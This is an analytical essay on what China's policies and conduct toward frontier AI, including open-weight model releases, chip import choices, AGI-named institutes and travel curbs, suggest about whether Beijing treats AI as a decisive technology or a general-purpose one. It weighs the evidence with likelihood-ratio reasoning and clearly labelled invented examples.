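# What China's conduct toward frontier AI shows about Beijing's beliefs

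## Who decides AI policy in China, and how conduct can show belief

Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest AI models, and the Chinese government has had a national AI strategy since 2017. People who study China disagree about what its leaders expect from the technology. "Beijing", meaning here the top leaders of the Communist Party and the government, may expect advanced AI to give lasting power to whichever country gets it first. Or it may expect AI to be more like electricity, with the gains going to the countries that use it widely and well. These expectations affect how hard China would race the United States and what it might agree to in talks. Outsiders cannot observe the leaders' beliefs directly, so they look at what the Chinese state does.

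In 2026 China's conduct seemed inconsistent, because the state let firms give away their best models while reportedly restricting foreign travel by the people who build them. On July 27 the company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download and adapt, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced K3 as the company's most capable model. Ten days before the release, the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open models, according to Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026). Yet in May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) had cited unnamed people who said that top AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed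 official approval to travel abroad.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, though the Chinese term for it, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download, run and modify. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 report from a German research institute, notes that developers of such models withhold the training code and data. Outsiders can build on the model but cannot recreate it. A state could therefore allow a model's release and still guard the know-how behind the next one.

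A decisive technology is one whose first owner gains a large and lasting advantage in power over rivals. Some people see AGI this way, and MERICS likens their view to the race for the atomic bomb. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, gets its value from slow and wide adoption across the economy, which economists call diffusion. MERICS notes that China's leaders regard AI as key to national security, but that alone doesn't show that they think it is decisive. A government that saw AI as the new electricity could say the same, spend heavily on it and worry about relying on foreign suppliers.

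### Who decides

Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, mapped the system in mid-2026 in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He warned that outsiders find its turf wars very hard to follow and that parts of the map are informed speculation. Real power lies with the Communist Party, which steers state bodies through reporting lines or through Party committees inside them. Xi heads the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and its smaller Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issued the two major development plans: the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative of August 2025, a programme to use AI across the economy and government. Bodies one level below the State Council issue almost all the regulations.

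| Body | Part in AI policy |
| --- | --- |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the work on AI+; has a hand in computing power and data |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Writes and enforces the binding AI rules; runs the registration and testing of models before release |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes AI in industry; co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them |
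| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises the leadership on science strategy; funds major national projects |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Handles export controls |

The NDRC's place in this table is the least certain. According to Sheehan, the leadership gave it the coordinating role after ChatGPT exposed an alarming gap with the United States, but never announced the decision. Outsiders don't seem to know how the coordination works or whether it works well.

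These bodies can work against each other, and they have different patrons. The CAC serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. MOST serves as the office of a science commission under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee. The NDRC has ties to Ding, to Li Qiang and to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who used to run it. The clearest rivalry is between the CAC, whose AI rules grew out of the Party's controls on online content, and the NDRC, whose job is to promote economic growth. In 2023 a new National Data Administration under the NDRC took over some of the CAC's power over data, with a mandate to put data to productive use. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan reads as a possible compromise. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews in sensitive fields of science, but MIIT took the lead on the final regulation in 2025.

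The top leaders can overrule any of these agencies, but they do not write the rules. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, followed two early regulations back to their origins and found little sign of top-down edicts. Xi sets the overall direction and has the final say, but mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers supply much of the content. A viral 2020 magazine article about the dangers facing food-delivery workers led within a year to provisions on algorithms that schedule workers. Technology companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes". A clause in a Chinese AI regulation may therefore result from lobbying or a public scandal and reveal nothing about the Politburo's views on AGI.

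A text signed by several agencies is better evidence of an agreed position than anything one of them publishes alone, because agencies with different interests had to approve it. The CAC alone issued the draft of the rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, but by December MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator had signed too. CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* lists MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and the education ministry among the authors.

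Local governments and private laboratories have more freedom than the image of a planned economy suggests. MERICS found that the central state supports chips most heavily and gives model developers much less direct help. Provinces and cities fill part of the gap with vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of a start-up's computing costs. Shenzhen is the most generous, offering up to 500 million yuan a year in total. The laboratories are mostly private firms with investors and rivals. Moonshot, for example, is a company that published K3 with the state's permission. Such permission is evidence about the state's beliefs only to the extent that a state with different beliefs would have stepped in.

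### How an act can count as evidence

A state has no single mind, so "what Beijing believes" here means the assumption about AI on which China's top leaders act when they commit money and political effort and make laws. We can infer it by comparing how well each candidate belief predicts what they do.

The measure for this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observed act is if the leaders hold one belief than if they hold another. For beliefs A and B,

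likelihood ratio = P(act | A) / P(act | B),

where P(act | A) is the probability of the act if the leaders hold belief A. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives

odds of A against B after the act = odds before × likelihood ratio.

How strongly an act favors A over B depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under each, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains. An act with a 2% chance under A and a 0.2% chance under B is as strong evidence for A as one with chances of 80% and 8%.

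Intelligence analysts use the same idea in a looser form. Heuer (1999) explains it with a medical comparison in the chapter on *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause one. Similarly, analysts who set out to confirm a favourite hypothesis collect a lot of evidence that also fits other hypotheses. Heuer recommends taking one item of evidence at a time and asking how well it fits each hypothesis.

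In this example, Beijing might believe that AI is decisive and near, that it is decisive but distant, or that it is a general-purpose technology. The acts and percentages are invented. Each percentage is the chance that the state would perform the act if its leaders held that belief.

| Invented act | Decisive and near | Decisive but distant | General-purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidises AI in hospitals and factories | 90% | 90% | 90% |
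| Opens a permanent office to plan for a world where one country owns AGI | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Commandeers the country's best chips for one emergency training run | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose an observer starts by giving each belief one chance in three, and the state then announces the hospital and factory subsidies. The subsidies are equally likely under all three beliefs, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer still gives each belief one chance in three. This is true even if the programme is huge and dominates the news for a month.

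Suppose the state opens the planning office instead. The likelihoods are 40, 40 and 10, so the probabilities become 44%, 44% and 11%. The observer has learned a good deal about how much power the leaders think AI will confer, but nothing about when they expect it to do so.

An emergency training run, by contrast, would raise the probability of "decisive and near" to 80%. If years pass without one, that probability falls to 10% and the other two beliefs rise to 45% each, because the chance of not seeing a run is 20% under "decisive and near" and 90% under each of the others. The absence of a run is strong evidence against a belief in imminent AGI, but it doesn't help distinguish a leadership that thinks AI is decisive but twenty years off from one that thinks of it as a technology like electricity.

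An observer who combined the two "decisive" beliefs would see their joint probability drop from 67% to 55% and might wrongly report that Beijing has doubts about the importance of AGI, when the whole drop comes from the belief about timing. An observer could also make the reverse mistake and take a sign that Beijing cares about AGI as a sign that it expects AGI soon.

For real cases, specialists would have to judge the percentages in such a table themselves, and their estimates would differ. They would also start with different views of how likely each belief is, so two who agree that an act favours one belief by four to one could still disagree about which belief is likelier. Nor can any amount of evidence lead them to the right answer if it is missing from the list of beliefs, and this list leaves out the possibility that the leadership has not made up its mind.

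### What gets in the way

Conduct can result from a shortage of chips rather than from beliefs about AGI. Krywko reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, so a company short of chips has reason to do it whatever anyone in Beijing thinks about AGI. A shortage also weakens the evidence from inaction. If China had too few good chips to make the emergency training run discussed earlier worthwhile, even leaders who thought AGI was near might hold off, say 70% of the time rather than the 20% implied by the table. With that one change, the absence of a crash programme lowers the probability of "decisive and near" from 33% to 28%, rather than to 10%. According to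 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a likelihood depends on background assumptions as well as on the hypothesis, and here it depends heavily on the assumption about chips.

An act may also serve several motives at once. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees the popularity of China's open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. MERICS attributes the government's older support for open-source software to a wish to depend less on foreign companies. A leadership with any of the three beliefs could have either motive. Each additional ordinary reason for an act brings its likelihood ratio closer to 1.

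An act may also be the work of one agency rather than the leadership. A strict CAC rule on chatbots could come from the CAC's long-standing worry about political content. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, three months after Xi had praised open models. Days later an account with ties to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. These moves could be parts of a single policy, or officials with different jobs could have acted separately. It helps to check who signed a measure, whether other agencies joined in, and whether the top leaders later endorsed or reversed it.

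### Which sources to trust

Published rules are the most reliable evidence that something happened as described, followed by leaders' speeches and then reports from unnamed officials. This ranking doesn't measure how much each source would reveal about Beijing's beliefs if it were accurate, and a leaked secret can reveal more than a public decree.

Anyone can check the wording, date and signature of a published rule. Li Qiang signed a new regulation on leaving and entering China. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on July 31, and it took effect on September 15. It allows officials to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export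 violations* (2026). The text doesn't show how often officials will use the power. The immigration authority says the regulation won't restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). Draft rules are weaker evidence than finished ones because agencies can still change them.

Speeches are harder to use as evidence of belief. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement when considering whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, because he might have said the same thing whatever he planned. Xi had a foreign audience to win over in his July speech, which is a reason for similar caution. But officials and companies also treat his speeches as instructions, so misdirecting them would work against his own aims. Rebecca Arcesati of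 MERICS notes in the DigiChina forum that, until the July speech, his fullest remarks on AI came from closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries.

Reports from unnamed officials are often the only source on measures the state does not publish, such as the travel approvals, but they can be much weaker evidence than a confirmed measure. In the earlier example, the invented planning office was four times as likely to exist if the leaders think AI "decisive" as if they think it "general-purpose". Suppose nobody outside can confirm that the office exists, and newspapers would report it 80% of the time if it did and 20% of the time, by mistake, if it did not. The chance of reading the story is then 44% if the leaders think AI decisive and 26% if they do not, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.7. A second outlet repeating the story doesn't raise the ratio. Reuters' *China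 Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) relayed the Bloomberg story but added that Reuters could not immediately verify it, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

A well-run secret programme would leave little for outsiders to find, so the absence of reports of one is weaker evidence of what Beijing believes than the absence of a public programme.

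Dates matter for every kind of source. Looking back at the 2017 plan, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as speech recognition and computer vision for surveillance. They had not yet seen what generative models could do. Although the plan is a highly official document, it is weak evidence of what the same leadership believes in 2026.

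## The view that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology

Many China specialists think that Beijing takes AI very seriously but isn't trying to reach AGI before the United States does. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has argued this at length. In April, Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that Chinese leaders' goal was to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. On a June podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", where "pilled" is slang for "convinced". In his view, Chinese leaders want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and think it becomes more powerful as it spreads through society.

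Chan (2026) sets out the full argument in *Does China care about AGI?*, published in his newsletter High Capacity on February 15. He begins by asking why Chinese and American policymakers see similar stakes in quantum computing, fusion and space but diverge on AI. Many people in Washington, he writes, think about AGI as they would about the atomic bomb and expect the balance of power to collapse if China gets it first. Chan finds little trace of this idea in Chinese policy. The AI+ initiative, for example, does not directly mention AGI.

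Beijing's view can't come from ignorance of AGI, because Chinese executives often talk about it. Some of this talk is marketing. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai and calls the term a business buzzword there. But the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot call AGI their goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a 25-minute talk on reaching AGI and then self-improving superintelligence.

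### Why Beijing might not be racing

One of Chan's three explanations is that people in China doubt how fast AI will advance and whether today's methods can lead to AGI. Many American executives believe current language models will get there with enough computing power. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 18 months. Chinese executives don't name dates that close. A senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years, but Chan describes even that warning as rare. Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and independent researcher Kristy Loke reported similar doubts in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025). They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising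 step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it.

Chan also thinks people in China don't expect AI to be a winner-take-all race. His evidence is a public discussion of AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, pointed out that the internet started in the United States but China soon led in consumer applications such as WeChat. If Beijing agrees with them, it has little to fear from coming second. But neither man speaks for the government, and Chan quotes no official who makes the same argument.

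*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025) offers some indirect support for this view. Rinehart recounts that an audience member at a Washington event asked whether Xi wouldn't find the American lead "nearly intolerable" if he believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy. Rinehart answers that Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term adoption. But Xi may find the lead intolerable and be unable to do much about it.

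Chan's remaining explanation is that Beijing sees AI as another technology like electricity, computers or the internet, not as a break in human history.

Doubt about the pace of progress concerns when AGI will arrive, while the other two explanations concern how much power it would confer. Leaders who doubted only the pace might still expect AI to be decisive eventually. Chan has better evidence about Beijing's views on timing than about its views on power. Doubt about timing is also the belief most likely to change, because a few impressive models could dispel it.

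### The comparison with Internet+

In 2015 the Chinese government launched Internet+, a programme to spread the internet through the economy and use it to improve everything from industry to public services. AI+ has the same form. Chan places both in a long series of campaigns that Beijing has called "informatization", "digitization" and "intelligentization". He writes that "nobody 'won' the internet" and that the question was who could make the most of it over the long run.

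According to Kong and Li's *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (2026), the Party's recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026 define AI as a general-purpose technology that drives "new quality productive forces", the official phrase for growth through advanced technology.

A government can hold this view and still compete hard. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan on the June podcast, compared China's cheap open models with its earlier success in 5G mobile networks. He attributed the American loss in 5G to standards, manufacturing and too little investment. Jeff Ding, a scholar of technology and national power, calls the AI contest a "diffusion marathon", which the Sinica Podcast contrasts with a sprint to AGI. A government can also hold this view and make AI a high priority. Matt Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks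 About AI*, that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about", but he still thinks Xi values it as an aid to a huge number of industries.

The Internet+ parallel is fairly weak evidence of what Beijing believes. A programme to spread AI is likely whatever the leaders think of AGI, like the hospital and factory subsidies in the invented example. Leaders who thought AI was unprecedented might be somewhat less inclined to reuse a ten-year-old template, but ministries tend to repeat what they know how to run. The parallel is more useful for showing that the view makes sense, since Beijing has put great effort into a technology before without supposing that whoever had it first would dominate everyone else.

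### Who is racing whom

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that there is a race to AGI, but they think it is among American companies. They say these companies invoke the threat of Chinese AGI when they lobby for energy projects, lighter regulation and access to copyrighted data.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's best evidence about China is how the government responded to a success. According to The Wire China, two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, matched the performance of leading Western models in 2024. This gave Beijing more reason to think it could win a race to AGI, but it responded by pushing adoption harder through AI+, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of large spending on a Chinese Manhattan Project. A 2024 Party resolution also led to a law promising private firms stronger rights, which would be an odd step if the state were about to take over their laboratories. Ó hÉigeartaigh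 and Loke also want Washington to cooperate with China on AI risks, a policy that is easier to defend if China isn't racing.

*China's AI industrial policy* (Chan, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a survey of policy tools. It summarises *Full Stack*, a report that Chan and four colleagues wrote for RAND, an American think tank. They found that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 but wasn't focused on "winning the race to AGI". It wanted an industry that could survive US sanctions and raise productivity across the economy, and it was particularly interested in robots and factory automation. In *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, Chan, Smith and colleagues credit private firms with most of the industry's growth and call the allocation of AI chips inefficient. A government in a hurry would presumably be more concerned about that inefficiency, although such governments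 can be wasteful too.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an anonymous essay from early 2025, presents the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer points to Xi's meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and to a huge lending programme from the Bank of China. The Skeptic replies that makers of hardware and cars got the best seats at that meeting, and that the bank's money also covers robots, drones and new materials. When the industry ministry funded "AGI", it asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips each, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters, and listed AGI alongside the metaverse. Baidu had to wait months for a licence before it could offer its chatbot to the public, and the Skeptic takes the delay as a sign that Beijing will give up speed for control.

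The Believer's most interesting argument is that prominent Chinese figures worry about AGI threatening human existence, which would make no sense if they thought AGI was impossible. That is a fair reply to the claim that nobody in China takes AGI seriously, but it doesn't show that Beijing expects AGI soon or wants to build it first.

The essay sides with the Skeptic, especially on government policy, because it finds no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. It defines "AGI-pilled" as thinking that AGI will probably arrive within years rather than decades. By that definition, a Politburo that expected AGI to decide the balance of power in 2050 would not count as AGI-pilled. The essay's conclusion is therefore strong evidence that Beijing does not expect decisive AI soon, but weak evidence that it sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

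### Chan's three tests

In the February essay, Chan also says he doesn't think Beijing is racing in secret, partly because Chinese officials and state bodies use the term AGI openly. A state institute in Beijing explicitly aims to build it. This openness makes a cover-up less likely, but it also counts somewhat against the claim that the state has no interest in AGI. Chan puts more weight on three things that a racing state would do and outsiders could see. One of them concerns the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that Washington had cleared for sale to China.

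| What a racing state would do | What Chan saw in February 2026 | Another possible reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Import as many H200 chips as it could | Caution, to leave room for Chinese chipmakers | Fear of relying on American supplies |
| Centralise computing power | A slow project to link scattered data centres, with no sign of a state takeover of those belonging to Alibaba or Tencent | Confidence that private firms use chips better than ministries would |
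| Close its best models to protect its advantage | Heavy promotion of open-source models | No lead to protect, and users to win abroad |

Chan could already see what Beijing was doing when he set out these tests, so the February results support his view less than successful predictions would. But he named the tests in public, so later events can count against his view. He wrote that if Beijing suddenly changed course on them, "we might want to take notice", which is a weaker commitment than promising to give up the view. He also set no thresholds, such as the number of imported H200s that would worry him.

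The test about open models has already become harder to score. In the summer of 2026, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, while press reports said Beijing was considering export limits on the most advanced ones.

The tests, like the invented training run, can detect a rush to build AGI but not a long-term plan to build it. A government that thought AGI would be decisive but was still far off could also protect its own chip industry, leave data centres to private firms and publish models to catch up.

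### Whether a chip shortage explains the same conduct

China is behind the United States and short of advanced chips, so its leaders might believe in AGI but lack the means to pursue it. The Believer in the ChinaTalk debate says, "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters." GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written when the US export controls were still recent, took Chinese officials' worry about scarce computing power as a sign that the controls were obstructing a new part of industrial policy.

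Chan accepts some of this. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, and that this approach is "partly driven by necessity". Efficiency is the clearest example. Chinese laboratories build models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and store numbers less precisely to save memory. Any developer short of chips would do this, whatever it thought about AGI. The emphasis on robots and self-driving cars is better evidence of a policy choice, because state programmes promote them directly, but China's strength in manufacturing would make them attractive anyway.

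The chip shortage can explain the lack of giant clusters and some of the open releases. But a state short of chips and racing to AGI would have more reason than a well-supplied one to buy every H200 on offer and to pool the chips it already had. Beijing limited H200 imports even after Washington relaxed its controls, which is hard to explain by scarcity. The evidence on pooling is less clear. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the new five-year plan, reads the national computing network as an attempt to pool resources and get more output from existing hardware, and a state racing to AGI might start the same way.

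The Skeptic in the ChinaTalk debate replies more directly that China lacked belief in AGI rather than chips, because nobody was willing to bet on gathering the chips together. By one estimate, China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough on paper for ten clusters of 100,000, but they sat in small clusters that were often underused. Ten is too generous, since many of these chips were much weaker than Nvidia's best. Even so, a government convinced that AGI was close could have built one or two large clusters, and nobody has found evidence that Beijing tried.

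Chan's testimony to Congress contains another possible reply. He describes China's drive to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". Beijing can evidently organise a crash programme when it wants one, and it chose chips. But a country that wanted AGI and couldn't rely on foreign suppliers would need the chips first. The Skeptic notes that economic or narrower military aims could justify the chip spending just as well, so the spending is poor evidence for either side.

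China's shortage of chips may also shape Beijing's beliefs about AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, suggests that each country imagines a future for AI that suits what it already has. Americans have plenty of chips and picture software that rapidly improves itself, while Chinese researchers have factories and robots and picture intelligence growing slowly through contact with the physical world. If she is right, Beijing's doubts about a sudden leap to AGI could be sincere and still fade once China had enough chips.

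Specialists were already less sure of the view by the autumn of 2026. In late July, after the release of Kimi K3, Chan wrote in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that China was much closer to the United States than people had thought, though he still held that the race was also about who uses the models and how. Thompson, who interviewed a dozen experts in September, found that confidence that China lacked interest in AGI was "weakening". The new evidence he cites is mostly about companies and researchers, including leaked remarks in which Liang told investors that he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described himself to Thompson as an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms are more committed to AGI than most people believe. Chan had acknowledged in February that several founders had such ambitions, so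 they count against his view only if Beijing has come to share them.

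## The view that Beijing is pursuing AGI as well as adoption

Some analysts think Beijing is pursuing AGI as well as pushing hard for adoption. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes a strategy with two "inseparable pillars". One is breakthroughs at the frontier, which would give China AGI under its own control. The other is the use of AI throughout the economy, which brings growth and helps the Party keep its legitimacy. In Johnson's account, each pillar strengthens the other, so a big adoption programme such as AI+ is not evidence against an AGI programme.

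William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang came to a similar view earlier, mostly by reading Chinese scientific papers and funding documents. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and Hannas was previously the CIA's senior expert on publicly available Chinese sources. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), published a year before ChatGPT appeared, they wrote that China sought a "first-mover advantage" through AI modelled on human cognition. More recently, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, praised China for concentrating on applications. CSET replied that they had overlooked China's state-sponsored pursuit of AGI, which continued alongside adoption.

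Johnson traces the AGI goal through official texts from 2017 to 2025, but often has to infer it. He says Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and he calls a 2025 session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. He quotes Xi at that session as urging the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity", but elsewhere translates the same Chinese words as "gaining the upper hand".

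### State institutes and local programmes

Johnson has firmer evidence in a series of institutes and local programmes with "general artificial intelligence" in their names.

| Date | Programme | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Basic research on agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. The city, MOST and the education ministry back it, and Peking and Tsinghua universities are partners |
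| May 2023 | Beijing's municipal measures on general AI | Pooled computing power, open training data, research funding, tests for AGI, and "new paths" towards it |
| 2023–2025 | Anhui province's three-year plan | A national competition with more than 300 teams, and subsidies for winners who bring their projects to Anhui |
| April 2025 | Shanghai's call for AGI projects | Work in five subfields, including brain-inspired AI and embodied AI, which learns by acting through a robot or in a simulated world |

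BIGAI is the best evidence of the four. The city and two central ministries backed it before the boom in language models to do basic research on human-like intelligence. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision expert who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. He wants AI to learn many tasks from little data, whereas language models need enormous amounts. In 2023 Zhu joined China's top political advisory body and proposed that the country treat AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons programme. That is close to calling AI decisive, but he probably would not have needed to propose it if the leadership already agreed.

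Anhui's programme looks more like ordinary investment promotion. The competition was for "innovation application", and the largest rewards went to teams that moved to the province. Inner Mongolia held a similar contest in a city that wants to attract data centres.

The names' value as evidence depends partly on how the Chinese term is translated, and CSET's own staff disagree about that. Hannas and Chang, interviewed by Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, said they had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers used the term interchangeably with "AGI". But a translator's note in CSET's version of Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* says that Chinese writers usually use it to mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. Hannas and Chang's reading fits BIGAI, given its mission, while the translator's fits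 a contest for applications in Anhui.

### Wuhan and the other routes to AGI

CSET claims that adoption may itself be a way to reach AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an attempt to do this across a whole city. Wuhan puts AI to work in factories, laboratories and public services, and the systems learn from what happens there as well as from existing text and images. The developers hope that this experience will make the systems more general. The city could then use them for more tasks, which would give them more to learn from.

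In 2021 the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into Wuhan's industry, science and commerce. By September 2024 the city's AI computing centre reportedly served 300 companies. In 2022 a Peking University group, with Zhu as chief scientist, set up a second institute to build a "large-scale social simulator", a society of millions of simulated people in which officials could try out policies and study their long-term effects. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and said it could also help monitor how people move through a large city. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the Wuhan system to other cities if it succeeds.

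Hannas, Chang and Chou show convincingly that state-backed scientists want to build AGI this way. The evidence that the scientists are getting closer is thin, because it comes largely from the developers' own descriptions. A simulator that predicted crowds would also be useful to a Chinese city government even if it never became intelligent. The evidence linking the simulator to the central government is also weaker than it first appears. Hannas, Chang and Chou say that a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main research funder, confirms state backing for the simulator, but the passage they quote is about realistic simulations for software agents in general and doesn't mention Wuhan. They call the document a guide for AGI research, but CSET later gave its subject as "Explainable, Generalizable Next-Generation AI".

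*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to robots, drones and vehicles. It quotes many senior Chinese scientists who think intelligence has to develop through contact with the physical world. In 2024 China's national standards library issued a guide to grading embodied AI, with AGI as the highest grade. Premier Li Qiang's 2025 work report listed embodied AI among the technologies to develop.

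However, a government that only wanted better robots would do much of this too. The city of Beijing's plan for 2025–2027 aims to deploy 10,000 robots and build a 100-billion-yuan industry. MERICS's *Embodied AI* attributes the national policies to China's large robotics industry and Xi's faith in technical solutions to economic and social problems. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, stress slow growth and an ageing population, and say only that leadership in the field could "in theory" put China ahead in the race to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Embodied Intelligence* traces the robotics drive to the effort to catch up with Korea, Japan and Germany that led to the industrial plan Made in China 2025. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of the research will speed up AGI and how much will just improve robots.

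### What funding several routes shows

Governments often fund several approaches to a scientific problem because they don't know which will work. China has further reasons to do so with AI. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that many leading Chinese scientists thought it unwise to rely on large models alone, and also pointed to "pragmatic" reasons for a varied research portfolio. One reason, according to The Washington Times (2025), is that American export controls on chips have pushed Chinese researchers to consider other kinds of system.

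Funding for institutes like BIGAI is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, but only weak evidence that the leadership thinks it would be decisive. Suppose leaders who thought AGI decisive but distant would back such an institute 90% of the time, and leaders who thought AI was a general-purpose technology would do so 60% of the time, because they fund a lot of ambitious science. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so someone who began with even odds would move to 60–40 in favor of the leaders thinking AGI decisive. Spreading money across brain science, robots and simulations is also some evidence that the leaders don't think AGI is near, since a government in a hurry would probably concentrate on the method that seemed closest to working.

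*China's Cognitive AI Research*, CSET's 2023 study of hundreds of papers, describes Chinese scholars as taking AGI seriously and working "under a mandate" to achieve first-mover advantage. CSET offers this as a reason to think Beijing considers AGI decisive as well as desirable. But being first can bring a country customers, patents or influence over technical standards without giving it lasting power over its rivals. Governments say they want first-mover advantage in many industries that nobody considers decisive.

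### What company leaders say

Chinese executives speak about AGI much more directly than officials do. Johnson quotes Alibaba's Eddie Wu as saying in September 2025 that AGI is "a certainty" and that the ultimate goal is superintelligence, AI that surpasses people. Much like CSET's scientists, Wu expects it to emerge after AI has learned from countless real-world tasks.

Johnson then says that remarks like Wu's and the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model show that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". This is a big jump, because Alibaba sells computing power and models, and a forecast of superintelligence is good for that business. If executives were repeating the state's position, officials would presumably also talk about AGI this way, but Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* finds official Chinese statements more cautious than the American debate.

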